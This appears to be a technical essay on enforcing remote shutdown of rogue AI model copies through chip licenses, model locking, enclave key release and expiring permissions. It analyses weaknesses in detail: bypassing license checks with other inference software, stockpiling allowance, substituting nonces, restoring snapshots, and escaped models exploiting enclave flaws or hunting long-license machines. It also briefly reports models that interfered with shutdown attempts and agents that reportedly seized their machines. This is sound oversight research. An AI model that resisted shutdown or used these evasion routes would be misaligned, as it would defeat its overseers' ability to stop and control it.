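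The blocks would take up little space. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000 for the whole block. Ten thousand blocks would then need 400 million transistors, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in an H100. Petrie treats this as the share of the chip's area, but the blocks also need wiring and transistor density varies across a chip, so the true area could be somewhat larger. Even if it were several times his estimate, size would not be a serious objection.

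The nonces are 128 bits long, which allows about 3.4 × 10³⁸ values. Petrie assumes a million chips, two licenses per block per day and five years of use. He calculates that the authority would issue 36 trillion licenses in that time, and that a new nonce would have about a 1 in 10²⁵ chance of matching the nonce of an old license. His formula uses 1,000 blocks per chip, but his total is correct only for 10,000. With 1,000 blocks, the chance is ten times smaller. The risk is negligible either way. Even a host who had collected all 36 trillion licenses and could try a billion new nonces every second would need about 300 million years to find a match, provided the nonces are really random. An attacker might try to bias the random number generator, so Petrie suggests combining several sources of randomness.

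Petrie also underestimates how much data a chip must send out. He puts it at about 10 kilobytes, which holds only 625 nonces of 16 bytes each. Ten thousand blocks would send 160 kilobytes. This is still tiny for an ordinary data center. If the owners deliberately keep a data center off the internet, however, they would regularly have to carry out a batch of random-looking numbers that could conceal stolen data, a concern Petrie raises himself.

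The burden on the authority is larger. A million chips with 10,000 blocks each, renewed twice a day, would need 20 billion signatures a day, or about 230,000 every second. Computers can do this, but the signing key would be in constant use, so it could not be locked in a safe. A modified design might let one signature cover all the nonces from a chip, but each block would then need a more complicated check.

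Defective blocks could also halt chips that have valid licenses. If, hypothetically, one block in a million were defective, about 1 percent of chips with 10,000 blocks would contain at least one. Manufacturers already know how to test circuits and work around faulty ones, and Petrie expects the same techniques to help here, but they would still be adding thousands of parts that serve only to disable the chip.

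Petrie aims to prevent unauthorized use of 10,000 or more chips. The main threat he considers is a secret private project with a budget of about a billion dollars. His 10,000-chip threshold is reasonable for preventing the training of new frontier models, but running a finished model takes far less hardware. Many large models can run on a single server with eight chips. A design that makes unlocking 10,000 chips too expensive could therefore meet his goal and still fail to stop one rogue copy.

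#### Blocks that work differently

To guard against undiscovered weaknesses, Petrie sketches three other kinds of block. One replaces the random nonce with the block's own number and a counter, and burns a fuse for each license, so daily licenses over five years would need about 2,000 fuses. Another uses a secret key that the block and the authority share, which might be more secure if quantum computers break today's public-key signatures.

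The third uses no cryptography. The manufacturer stores 10,000 secret bits in the block and gives the authority a copy. For each license, the block picks 50 positions at random, and the authority must supply the bits at those positions. After 100 licenses, a host who has recorded them knows up to half of the secret. Petrie calculates that the host would then have to guess about 25 unknown bits, which would take up to 2²⁵ attempts, or about a year at one attempt per second.

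This seems too optimistic, because it assumes that the host keeps guessing at the same 50 positions. If the host instead asks for new positions before each guess, it knows each bit with a probability of one half and otherwise guesses right half the time. It therefore gets each bit right with a probability of three quarters, and all 50 with a probability of (3/4)⁵⁰, or about 1 in 1.8 million. At one attempt per second, success takes about three weeks on average, or six if the block also waits a second before choosing new positions. The designer could fix this with a longer secret or longer delays.

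### Old licenses and saved allowances

A host who wants to keep running after the authority refuses permission could reuse an old license or save up permission in advance.

To prevent reuse of old licenses, the firmware chip stores the highest license number it has used. This defense fails if the host can copy the chip's memory and later restore it, because that erases the record of any license used since the copy. A security block relies on nonces instead, so it doesn't need a record of past licenses.

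It is harder to stop owners from saving up licenses, because firmware licenses are files that the chip can use at any time. If an authority sends one license a week and the owner runs the chip only every other week, the owner has 26 spare licenses after a year, enough to run the chip every week for another six months. Petrie proposes that the authority issue more licenses only after the chip sends a signed report showing that it has used its earlier ones.

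Nonces prevent a host from stockpiling unused licenses, but allowance can still build up inside the block. Each valid license adds to the remaining allowance, and nothing in the published procedure prevents a block from requesting another before it has used up the last one. The allowance grows if the authority renews too early. It can also grow if the authority renews on schedule, because the block counts operations, not hours. Suppose each license covers 12 hours of work at full speed and the authority issues two a day. A chip that works at half speed saves 12 hours' worth every day, and after a month it could run at full speed for 15 days without a new license. Losing power would erase this reserve, since allowances restart at zero, but a host preparing for a shutdown would keep the power on.

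A chip might request too many licenses and save the unused allowance. Aguirre noted this problem in 2022 and thought designers could deal with it, which seems right. The authority can't rely on asking a chip how much allowance is left, because the main type of block has no secret key to sign its report and the host could change the figure on the way. A simpler solution is for each license to set the allowance to a fixed amount instead of adding to it, so that no chip could hold more than one license's worth. This has to be built into the circuit before the chip is made.

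Because the blocks in the main design have no secret key, the authority also can't verify which chip a request came from. A firmware license works only on the chip whose number it carries, but a block's request contains just a random number, or nonce. An owner with 1,000 registered chips could switch off 100 of them and submit nonces from 100 smuggled chips instead. The authority would limit how many chips run, but it couldn't be sure of refusing a particular chip. Blocks with a shared secret key would largely close this gap, because the authority has to know which block it is dealing with to choose the right key. This is a good reason to include some of them on every chip, in addition to the reason Petrie gives.

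### Licensing a chip or a model

Both designs license chips without checking which model a chip is running. This suits their original purpose of stopping smuggled chips, which are a problem whatever they are used for. But a rogue model may be running on a chip with a valid license.

Suppose copies of an escaped model are hidden on 50 servers at a large cloud company. The servers keep requesting licenses for their ordinary customers' work, and the authority keeps granting them. To stop the copies, the authority has to find out which servers they are on and refuse licenses for those chips, which also stops all other work there. If it can't find the copies, it can stop renewing licenses for every chip that might be involved. Petrie suggests that regulators could delay licenses broadly in this way if a frontier model turned out to have very dangerous capabilities. But hospitals and banks that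 use the same chips would also lose the use of them.

A license for a particular model would be more precise. The table compares the options, assuming that the chips enforce them perfectly.

| The authority refuses a license for | What stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| One chip | Everything on that chip | The same model on other chips |
| One model, on every chip | All recognized copies of the model | Other models on the same chips |
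| One model on one chip | That model on that chip | The same model elsewhere, and other work on that chip |

Petrie names licenses for specific weights or approved workloads as future work. His current blocks could not enforce them, because a block that routes packets or adds numbers handles only a tiny part of the computation and cannot recognize a model. A FlexHEG device is better suited to this, since its guarantee processor checks all the data going in and out. Large models are harder to recognize because each chip holds only a portion of the weights. Petrie and colleagues envisage guarantee processors that exchange signed receipts about their work, so that a group of chips can together establish what they are running.

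A device could recognize a model by computing a hash of the model's weights and comparing it with the hash in the license. This identifies only exact copies, because changing a single number in the weights changes the hash, so a host could easily evade a list of forbidden models. A list of permitted models would block the altered copy, but every new model and every customized version of an old one would then need approval before anyone could run it. Thousands of researchers and companies make such versions, so the authority would have to either approve most of them automatically or delay a lot of harmless work.

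Even an exact match identifies only the weights. A rogue instance may have the same weights as the well-behaved instances that millions of people use, so refusing the model everywhere would stop them all. That might be right if the model itself is dangerous. But if one instance has gone wrong because somebody gave it bad instructions, the authority would want to refuse the model only on the chip running that instance, and it would still have to find out which chip that is.

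Tegmark and Omohundro suggest a simpler kind of model license, a program with a built-in expiration date. Secure chips would not run it after that date, so nobody would have to contact the chips. But the authority could not make the program expire sooner in an emergency. A company that wanted quick shutdown would have to release a new copy every few days.

Another approach is to encrypt the weights. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes "model locking", in which chips encrypt a model as they train it and only authorized chips can decrypt and run it. A thief who copies the file gets nothing usable. Al Ramiah and colleagues rate model locking as highly resistant to tampering if the hardware is secure, but difficult to implement and one to five years of research away. They consider licensing through firmware easy to introduce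 but weak against tampering.

Model locking controls who can start using a model. It doesn't restrain the developer who trained the model, as Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge, and it offers no obvious way to stop a chip that has already received the decryption key. Stopping that chip would require a key that expires. Petrie and colleagues propose a related system, "controlled deployment", in which a model runs only on specified FlexHEG devices that prevent anyone from extracting it or removing its safeguards. If those devices also needed a license that expires, the authority could stop the model on each of them, and the host could not move the weights to an ordinary chip.

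Another idea from Petrie and colleagues would weaken shutdown. To limit the license issuer's power, an authority could sign popular models as safe, and devices would then always run them, even without a current license. Most chips that serve AI models to the public might operate this way, which would spare their owners from renewing licenses. But the approval would be irrevocable, and they warn that people may not discover what a model can do until long after its release. If one of these widely used models turned out to be dangerous, withholding licenses would no longer stop it.

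## Whether a copy of a model can run without the check

An expiring license stops a copy of a model only if something on the machine checks the license and blocks the copy when the license isn't valid. This can fail in three ways.

The machine may never run the check. If the check is part of one program, the host can run the weights in another program that lacks it.

Altered software may run the check and ignore its result, so the model keeps running after the check correctly reports that the license has expired.

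A machine may also hold a valid license that it should never have received. For example, a host might tell the authority that a server analyzes medical scans when it really runs a stolen model. The authority would then sign a genuine license based on false information, and the check would work as designed and let the model run.

Each failure needs its own remedy. The model has to be useless without the check, the decision has to be made where the host can't change it, and the authority needs better evidence than the host's own report.

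### Whose cooperation the check needs

A developer could train a model to stop when it receives a particular signed message. This works only if the model behaves as trained, and in researchers' tests some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. Anyone who has the weights could also retrain the model to ignore the message.

A check in the host's software doesn't rely on the model's cooperation, provided the model can't change that software. But a model that has taken control of its machine, as OpenAI's agents reportedly did in July, can do whatever a hostile host can. If a copy is stolen, the thief wants to avoid shutdown, however obedient the model is.

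So a scheme meant to stop any rogue instance can't rely on the model or the host. A useful test is whether the copy would still stop if the two worked together and controlled all the ordinary software on the machine.

### Checks in the code around the model

A model's weights need a program to load them and do the arithmetic, and many programs can do this. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary*, part of a guide to running a company's model on somebody else's machines, lists four and says a custom program would also work. One of the four, vLLM, is open source, so anyone can read and change it. If a developer ships its model with a program that checks for a license, a host who can read the weights can load them into vLLM instead.

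Stronger signatures wouldn't prevent this, because vLLM never asks for a license.

A developer can make the check more tedious to remove by using an unusual file format or scattering checks throughout the program. But an engineer would have to work out the format only once, and could then share the converted file.

Software checks are still useful when the host is honest. A hospital that licenses a model has little reason to break its contract to keep a forbidden copy running. An AI agent without administrator rights may also be unable to alter the program that runs it. But if the host and the model work together, they can remove the check in an afternoon.

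### Locks in the weights

Because the host can replace the code, some researchers have put the lock into the weights. The developer removes some important weights before giving out the file, and the model then gives useless answers in any program until somebody restores them. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free*, describe a version called ADALOC:

1. In each layer of the network, ADALOC scores every neuron by adding up the sizes of its weights, ignoring minus signs. A neuron with weights 0.9, −1.2 and 0.4 scores 2.5, while one with weights 0.1, −0.1 and 0.05 scores 0.25.
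2. It picks the 5 percent of neurons with the highest scores and saves their weights in a separate file, which it calls the key. This key is a piece of the model and has nothing to do with cryptography.
3. It sets those weights to zero in the original. The developer can now give out the locked model.
4. An authorized user writes the saved weights back, and the model works again.

The table shows the results for an image classifier on three standard collections of pictures. The first two have ten categories, so random guessing is right 10 percent of the time. CIFAR-100 has a hundred categories, so guessing is right 1 percent of the time.

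| Pictures | With the key | Without the key | Without the key, after an attacker retrains the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 92.60% | 10.01% | up to 28.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.26% | 10.00% | up to 26.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 88.88% | 1.02% | up to 6.1% |

The locked model does no better than guessing. The lock also worked on a language model that sorts news articles into four subjects, reducing its accuracy from 87.2 to 25.3 percent.

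ADALOC's main advance is that the lock survives updates. Companies often retrain a model on new data, which can accidentally repair the damage the lock does to the model. After such an update, models with three earlier kinds of lock scored between 76 and 87 percent on CIFAR-100 without their keys. ADALOC restricts updates to the weights in the key, so the rest of the model, which everyone has, never changes. Authorized users usually lose little accuracy from this restriction, although one language model lost about 8 percentage points on a test of sentiment in tweets.

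Wang and colleagues also offer a theorem, but the measurements are much better evidence that the lock works. Under certain assumptions, the theorem shows that removing the largest 5 percent of the weights in every layer multiplies the main part of a limit on the variance of the network's output by at most 0.95 per layer. For a network with 12 layers, 0.95¹² is about 0.54, so the theorem alone would allow more than half of the variance to remain. Also, shrinking all the outputs equally wouldn't change which answer scores highest.

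#### How hard the lock is to break

The attacker in these tests has the complete locked model, knows how the network is built and has up to a fifth of the relevant data, but doesn't have the key. The missing weights are set to zero, so the attacker can see which ones they are. Any values that make the model work would do in their place. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that cracking such a network might take a supercomputer millions of years, but that would matter only if the attacker had to recover the original values.

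The attack reported in the last column of the table was probably weak, so the results are less reassuring than they look. The attacker had a fifth of the Fashion-MNIST training set, which is 12,000 labeled pictures, and reached 28.3 percent accuracy. A simple classifier trained from scratch on that many pictures typically gets about 80 percent right, so the attacker would have done better to train a new model than to repair the stolen one. A more skillful attacker could presumably repair much more of it. The experiments tested only one repair method, ordinary retraining, and the analysis leaves out attackers who exploit the rule ADALOC uses to pick weights.

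A lock that forced a thief to do a lot of retraining would be more valuable on a frontier model, because the thief couldn't cheaply train a replacement. But all the models in the experiments sort pictures or text into categories, so the experiments don't show how well the lock would hold on a model that writes text or code. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such models may not depend so heavily on a small set of weights.

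The bigger problem for shutdown is that once a host unlocks the model by writing the missing weights back, it has an ordinary working model that it can run and copy forever. The developer can use a new key for the next version, but the old version still works with the old key. The paper leaves ways of revoking a key to future work.

The paper recommends keeping the key inside protected hardware, which would avoid this problem. The hardware would do the calculations for the missing neurons and never reveal their weights. The paper puts the secure memory available to such programs at around 10 megabytes. Five percent of the weights in a 397-billion-weight model, stored at one byte each, would take up about 20 gigabytes, or about 2,000 times as much. Some newer hardware has enough protected memory for this, but a developer using it may as well protect the whole model.

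### The limits of software-only enforcement

An ordinary program is a sequence of bits, and any computer can copy it exactly. This makes time limits as hard to enforce as bans on copying. Suppose a program counts how long it has been running and stops after a day. The host can save the program and its memory in the first minute and reload them whenever the day runs out. The program can't detect this, because all its information about the outside world, including the time, comes through the host. A nonce doesn't help, because the host can give the restored program the same "random" numbers as before, so the program generates the same nonce and accepts the old license.

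*On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2001) proved that no method can scramble every program so thoroughly that nobody could find the check and remove it. An ideal scrambler would give people who have the code no more information than they could get by trying out inputs. The paper describes a program with a hidden password for which this is impossible. Someone who can only try inputs has practically no chance of guessing the password, but someone who has the code, however scrambled, can feed it back into the program as an input, and the program then outputs its secret.

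This result rules out a universal method of scrambling programs, but it leaves open whether someone can hide a license check in an AI model. Cryptographers have since found weaker kinds of scrambling that work in theory, though they are far too slow for a model with billions of weights.

Perfect scrambling would solve the problem of the restored copy only if the program required a signature on each question before answering. Every copy would then require the same signature, so the authority could stop them all by refusing to sign new questions. Homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to calculate with encrypted numbers, would have a similar effect, because the host would run the encrypted model and get an encrypted answer that only the key holder could read. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) rules out homomorphic encryption for now because it is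 not mature enough for the scale and speed that AI models need.

Another cryptographic method could deal with some false pretenses by letting a host prove which model produced an answer without revealing the weights. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, puts the slowdown at several orders of magnitude. At three orders of magnitude, an answer that normally takes one second would take about 17 minutes.

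#### Programs that nobody can copy

Quantum physics offers another way to prevent copying, because no machine can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. *Quantum Copy-Protection and Quantum Money* (Aaronson, 2009) shows that a program stored in such a state can be usable but impossible to duplicate in an idealized setting, where everyone can consult a certain black box and nobody can look inside it. This can't work for a program whose behavior people can learn by trying inputs, since they can write their own version. That is a worry for language models, because companies already train models on the answers of other models, though the imitation is rarely perfect.

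In *Secure Software Leasing*, Ananth and La Placa (2021) studied a more modest goal, which is to let the owner of a leased quantum program verify, once the user returns it, that the user hasn't kept a working copy. They proved that this is impossible for some programs under standard cryptographic assumptions. They also built a scheme for a narrow class of programs that give the same answer to almost every input, such as password checkers.

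Neither idea is close to protecting a modern AI model. Quantum computers are still small and error-prone. Some designs need only a small quantum token alongside an ordinary program, but they also require scrambling that program, which is impractical for a program as large as a modern model.

Quantum protection wouldn't provide remote shutdown either. A host with the only copy of an uncopyable program can keep running it, and a hostile host won't return one it has leased. The main benefit would be that a rogue copy couldn't be duplicated.

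### Weights that only an enclave can decrypt

*Confidential LLM Inference (2025)* compares three ways to protect a running language model (changing the model, cryptographic methods and protected hardware) and concludes that only protected hardware is practical today. This hardware is usually a secure enclave, an area of a processor that the machine's operator can't read or alter. The developer encrypts the weights and releases the decryption key only to an enclave that passes remote attestation, in which the hardware signs a report showing what software the enclave is running.

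Pattern Labs and Anthropic set out a design for releasing the key, and NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes a similar one with a nonce. Put together, the procedure is as follows:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and leaves the decryption key with a key service. The host gets only the encrypted file.
2. The host starts the enclave, and the hardware computes hashes of the software in it.
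3. The enclave contacts the key service over the host's network and receives a nonce.
4. The enclave creates a new pair of keys, one public and one private. The hardware signs a report that contains the hashes, the nonce and the public key.
5. The key service checks the signature and the nonce, and compares the hashes with its list of approved values. It refuses if, for example, the firmware is unexpected or a security feature is off.
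6. If everything is in order, the key service encrypts the decryption key with the enclave's public key and sends it back.
7. The enclave decrypts the weights into its protected memory and starts to answer requests.

The report includes a public key because the host carries all the messages. Without the public key, a host could start a genuine enclave, forward its report and have the decryption key sent to a different program. The reply is encrypted with the public key, so only the enclave, which has the matching private key, can decrypt it.

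Requiring the host to get a decryption key from a key service is much stronger than a software check. The host can't skip the check, because without the key it has only an encrypted file. It can't override the result, because the decision happens on the key service's computer.

Obtaining the key under false pretenses is also harder, because the hardware attests to which software is running. Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2026) explains that an Amazon cloud customer can tie a key to one exact version of an enclave, or to any enclave signed by the same developer. Tying it to the exact version is safer for shutdown, because under the looser rule someone who stole the developer's signing certificate could write a program that leaks the weights and still receive the key.

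#### What the report doesn't prove

Attestation identifies the program but can't show that it is safe. If the approved version contains a hidden flaw, the hardware will correctly report that this version is running. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that each party should independently build the program from the same source code and check that the results are identical. They also warn that an attacker who takes over the developer's cloud administrator account could edit the release rules and decrypt the weights.

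If a rogue instance runs the approved program with the approved weights, its report is true and the key service will release the key. The authority has to learn in some other way that this instance should not run.

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists several dangers that its system doesn't protect against, including a compromised key-release administrator, physical attacks and flaws in the code that runs the model. These flaws are especially relevant to a rogue model because the enclave protects the code from the host but not from the model, which also runs inside the enclave. A model that could exploit such a flaw might send out its own weights unencrypted.

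The design from Pattern Labs and Anthropic reduces this risk by limiting the enclave to a single, predefined channel to the outside and to the code needed to run the model. An agent's tools, such as a web browser or a program that executes code, should therefore stay outside the enclave.

Enclaves also hinder investigators. A cloud company that suspects a customer of running a rogue model can't read the enclave's memory to check, though it can see how busy the machine is and where it sends data. A thief with readable weights could rent an enclave for this privacy.

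### When the enclave already has the key

Like model locking, key release controls who can start a model but doesn't stop an instance that already has the key. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes attestation as "typically a one-time startup event", after which it adds no delay to individual requests. So if 100 copies start on Monday and the authority disables the key service on Tuesday, all 100 can still answer requests on Wednesday.

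If the host cooperates, a running copy is easy to stop. NVIDIA points out that the operator can still switch the machine off or block its network. After that, the copy can't start again without a new key, so refusing the key keeps it shut down.

A hostile host will keep the power on, so its copies would stop only when machines crash or need repair. If each of the 100 copies had a 1 in 30 chance of crashing on any day (an invented figure), about 36 would still be running after 30 days.

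Copies that are already running can be stopped only if their permission expires. Issuing a new key isn't enough, because the old key still opens the old file and the enclave has already decrypted the weights. The enclave's program would have to request permission again, say every hour, and erase the weights if it received no valid reply. The host couldn't remove this rule before starting the enclave without changing the hashes in the report, and the hardware would prevent changes afterwards. The enclave would then be close to a licensed chip, except that it would enforce the license for a particular model. It would still need a measure of time that the host can't falsify.

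Renewal carries the same outage risk as a chip license, so developers have a commercial reason to prefer a one-time check, even though that check is worse for shutdown.

### Readable copies elsewhere

An enclave can enforce the check only on an encrypted copy of the weights. Anyone with an unencrypted copy can run the model on an ordinary machine without contacting the key service. Public weights are unencrypted from the start, and secret weights usually have unencrypted copies too, because developers normally train a model outside an enclave and encrypt it afterwards.

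Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to deal with those copies. The developer can guard the training machines closely and destroy the readable weights as soon as it has encrypted them, or it can train the model inside an enclave so that even the developer never has direct access to the weights. They consider the second option for models with dangerous capabilities, but leave its design out of their paper.

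The second option would be a major change, because researchers inspect and modify weights all the time and would have to do so inside enclaves as well. It would still be valuable against rogue models, since a model that escapes from its developer's own network is likely to take any readable copy it finds there.

### What companies offer now

Several companies already sell or describe systems of this kind, usually under the name "confidential inference". These systems are meant to keep users' data private and prevent the theft of weights.

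The paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic sketches how to build such a system and doesn't claim that Anthropic runs its own models this way. Anthropic's announcement of the paper, *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, presents the tools as a way to better secure Anthropic's model weights and its users' data. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes a product that runs models in an enclave and lets customers check the attestation report before they send any data. According to Wang and colleagues, Google's Private AI Compute places models such as Gemini in enclaves on Google's own AI chips.

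NVIDIA's version is the closest to the problem of remote shutdown because it is meant for models that run on other companies' machines. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* dates the first general release of its open-source design to May 2026. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* mentions "emergency disablement of key release" alongside events such as key-service outages and certificate replacement. An operator therefore has a recognized emergency procedure for preventing new starts of the model.

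Pattern Labs and Anthropic propose a stricter arrangement for particularly risky models, in which the key service stays offline except when an enclave needs to decrypt the weights. They intend this to protect against theft, but it would also help with shutdown, because nobody would have to notice a rogue copy in time to block its next start.

The slowdown from confidential computing is no longer a strong objection to using it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs (2026)* treats the feasibility of confidential inference as settled and measures only how much it slows the model. In NVIDIA's own test, a model with 397 billion weights processed between 1.0 and 7.5 percent less text per second with the protection on. NVIDIA sells the chips and so has an interest in a low figure, but even twice that slowdown would be acceptable for a dangerous model. The protection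 now covers up to eight chips working together, whereas Petrie and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that it did not yet support more than one.

### Checks in the chip

A host who has readable weights can run them outside an enclave, on the same chip. If the chip itself won't compute anything without a license, the host can't run the weights on it without one, whatever software they use. The host would have to break the chip, find one without the restriction or obtain a license by deception. Tegmark and Omohundro want chips to go further and run only programs that come with a mathematical proof that they follow the rules. They think language models are too messy inside for such proofs, and expect AI to help rewrite what the models have learned as ordinary code that people can verify. Until that happens, a chip with strict enough rules would block all copies of today's models, including well-behaved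 ones.

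## Network connection, clocks and the delay before a copy stops

A chip that won't compute without a license normally needs a network connection to replace each license before it expires and keep running. The other kind of remote shutdown, a stop signal, needs the connection to halt the chip.

Suppose a storm cuts a data center off from the authority for three days. Under a scheme based on stop signals, every machine there fails open and keeps running. A hospital with its own line to the data center is unaffected, but the authority can't stop a rogue copy there until somebody repairs the connection. Under a licensing scheme, the machines fail closed. The rogue copy halts when its license runs out, but so does the hospital's software, and legitimate users lose work.

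Making copies stop when they can't renew their licences is the right default for stopping rogue copies, but it also makes the licensing service a tempting target. Somebody who wanted to shut down a country's AI services could disable the licensing servers and wait for the licences to expire, without forging any messages.

The security blocks Petrie designed lose their allowance when the power fails, so a machine needs both electricity and a fresh license to restart. Storms often take out the power and the network together. Recovery could also be slow, because a million chips with 10,000 blocks each would need ten billion signatures to restart. An authority with only enough capacity for routine renewals twice a day would take 12 hours to produce them.

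### Licensing a site that is never online

Some owners keep a data center off the internet. An authority can still license the chips there, because a chip can check a license no matter how the file arrived. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests delivering the license on a physical drive. In Petrie's firmware design, the owner collects its chips' identity numbers and sends them to the regulator by email or through a website. The regulator signs the licenses, and the chip manufacturer could then distribute them from its existing servers. This spares the regulator from running much of the system, and the manufacturer still can't approve anyone by itself.

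With security blocks, somebody has to carry the nonces out of the building first and then bring the licenses back in.

The usual name for this, "offline licensing", is a little misleading. The chip can be offline, but somebody must still ask the authority for every renewal, and the authority can refuse. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe check-ins that may be digital or go through people. Approval could normally be automatic, but the authority could refuse if, for instance, the owner had moved the chip to a prohibited country.

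*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a variant in which the chip periodically shares certificates and loses some of its functions unless confirmation that they arrived comes back in time. An owner who cut off the outgoing information would therefore lose some of the chip's functions.

Delivery by hand is slow, which limits how quickly the authority can stop a copy. A courier who visits once a week can't supply 12-hour licenses and has to leave at least a week's permission each time. A careful owner will ask for more in case the courier is late. So the sites that outsiders find hardest to observe would probably get the longest permissions.

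### How long a copy keeps running

For a licensed machine that works as designed, the time from the start of rogue behavior to the halt is

stopping delay = D + R + kT

D is the time the authority takes to detect the behavior and decide to refuse further licenses. R is the time left on the machine's current license at that moment. The host also holds k unused licenses, each lasting a time T.

The formula follows from what the host can do before and after the decision. Before the decision, the host renews as usual, because the authority doesn't yet know anything is wrong. Afterward, it gets no new licenses and can use only the rest of its current license and then any unused ones it holds. If nobody ever detects the copy, D is unbounded and the authority keeps renewing the rogue machine's license.

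In this example, licenses last 12 hours and the machine has none in reserve. A copy goes rogue at 9am on Monday, and the authority decides to refuse further renewals at 3pm on Tuesday, so D is 30 hours. The machine last renewed its license at 8am on Tuesday, so it runs for another 5 hours after the decision and halts at 8pm, 35 hours after the copy went rogue. If it had renewed just before the decision, it would have run for another 12 hours instead of 5. On average, a machine has 6 hours left when the decision is made.

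If licenses last 7 days and the machine holds two in reserve, then after the same decision it has up to 7 days left on its current license and another 14 from the reserve. Including D, the copy runs for 15 to 22 days. Most of this time comes from the reserve, so an authority that wants quick shutdown should remove reserves before fine-tuning the length of a license.

Even 12 hours is long compared with the half hour that OpenAI gives its own staff to pause a suspicious agent. An authority could issue one-hour licenses, but it would have to sign 12 times as many, and any outage longer than an hour would halt every machine in the scheme.

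### Choosing the length of a license

The opposite problem arises when the authority's service fails and no machine is rogue. The table compares four arrangements during a three-day outage. In all four, machines run all the time, licenses count hours, and renewal dates are evenly spread. Unless noted otherwise, each machine renews just as its license runs out.

| Arrangement | Machines that halt in a three-day outage | Average time lost per machine | Longest wait after a decision to refuse |
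|---|---|---|---|
| 12-hour licenses, no reserve | All | 2.75 days | 12 hours |
| 7-day licenses, no reserve | About 3 in 7 | 15 hours | 7 days |
| 7-day licenses, no reserve, renewed with half the time left | None | None | 7 days |
| 7-day licenses, two in reserve | None | None | 21 days |

During a three-day outage, every machine with a 12-hour license halts within the first 12 hours. With 7-day licenses, only the machines due to renew in those three days halt, which is 3 out of 7 if renewal dates are spread evenly across the week. If every owner renewed on Mondays, an outage from Sunday to Tuesday would halt every machine, while one from Tuesday to Thursday would halt none.

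The renewal rule in the third row is much better than the one in the second. If machines renew when half their time is left, each always has at least 3.5 days left on its license, and the longest wait after a refusal is still 7 days. Certbot, a program that renews website certificates, follows this rule for any certificate that lasts less than ten days, according to the digital-rights group EFF. The rule requires twice as many signatures and raises the average wait from 3.5 days to 5.25. It also works only if each new license replaces the time left on the old one instead of adding to it.

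No license length can both keep machines running through long outages and stop a rogue copy quickly. The chip can't distinguish an outage from a refusal, because in both cases no license arrives. If every machine can survive a three-day outage, a rogue copy can also run for at least three days after the authority refuses it. If the authority wants to be sure of stopping a hostile host within 12 hours, any longer outage will halt every machine.

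Petrie's 2025 paper assumes two licenses a day in its calculations, but its main remedy for a broken network is to make licenses valid for days, which gives people time to set up satellite links or carry storage devices by hand. Both choices are reasonable, though a machine whose license is valid for several days also takes several days to stop.

The authority could issue long licenses for a hospital's few chips and short ones for a cluster that can run the largest models. This would reduce the harm from an outage. However, a thief or an escaped model would then look for the machines with long licenses, and a few chips may be enough.

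### The web's experience with expiry

Websites have faced the same choice for decades. A site proves its identity with a certificate, a signed file from a company or charity called a certificate authority. Like a license, the certificate expires on a set date. If a thief steals the site's private key, the authority can also revoke the certificate. Revocation works like a stop signal, because it reaches a browser only if the browser checks a status service or has a recent list of revoked certificates.

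Browsers have commonly loaded the page even when the certificate status service didn't answer, because a fault in that service would otherwise have made huge numbers of healthy sites unreachable. The check therefore fails open, and an attacker who can impersonate a site on someone's network can often block the status query too.

The certificate authorities and browser makers have since concluded that revocation isn't enough. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), a rule change by their joint standards body, describes status queries that time out or that browsers abandon. It also says that issuers don't consistently revoke certificates on time, even when the rules clearly identify which ones they must revoke. By contrast, it calls validity periods "incredibly reliable".

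The CA/Browser Forum therefore voted to shorten certificate lifetimes. Twenty-five issuers voted in favor, none voted against and five abstained. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla also voted in favor. The maximum lifetime used to be 398 days. According to the forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*, it fell to 200 days in March 2026 and will fall to 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029. The forum had already voted in 2023 to make one of the main online status checks optional.

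Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that issues free certificates, is going slightly further. Its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans* gives the current default as 90 days, which was short enough to encourage automatic renewal but long enough for people to manage by hand. Let's Encrypt also offers 6-day certificates to anyone who wants them. *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days* says the default will drop to 64 days in February 2027 and 45 days a year later, and advises sites to renew about two thirds of the way through a certificate's lifetime. A site that follows this advice with a 45-day certificate can survive an outage of about 15 days, whenever it starts.

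This is good evidence that expiry works better than revocation when connections are unreliable, but weaker evidence that licenses can be as short as a shutdown scheme would need. Reducing the maximum lifetime of web certificates to 47 days is taking four years, and that is still 94 times as long as a 12-hour license. Let's Encrypt says the vast majority of its certificates still last 90 days.

Web certificates also differ from chip licenses in who controls the machine that checks the expiry date. A browser runs on the computer of the visitor, whom the certificate protects, and the owner of a site with an expired certificate can't change that computer's clock. A licensed chip sits in a machine that belongs to the host, who may want the check to fail. The web's experience therefore shows that expiry is reliable when the person who controls the checking machine wants an accurate result, which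 a hostile host does not.

### When expiry disables the wrong machines

A Firefox outage in 2019 shows what can happen when a renewal goes wrong. Mozilla, which develops the Firefox browser, requires a signature on every add-on, a small program that gives the browser extra features. Just after 1am UTC on May 4, a certificate behind nearly all of those signatures expired. More than 15,000 add-ons existed at the time (Mozilla, *Technical Details on the Recent Firefox Add-on Outage*, 2019), and almost all of those in use stopped working for millions of people (Saint-Andre and Miller, *Firefox Add-On Outage Technical Report*, 2019).

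Nobody had attacked anything, and the add-ons were as safe as they had been the day before.

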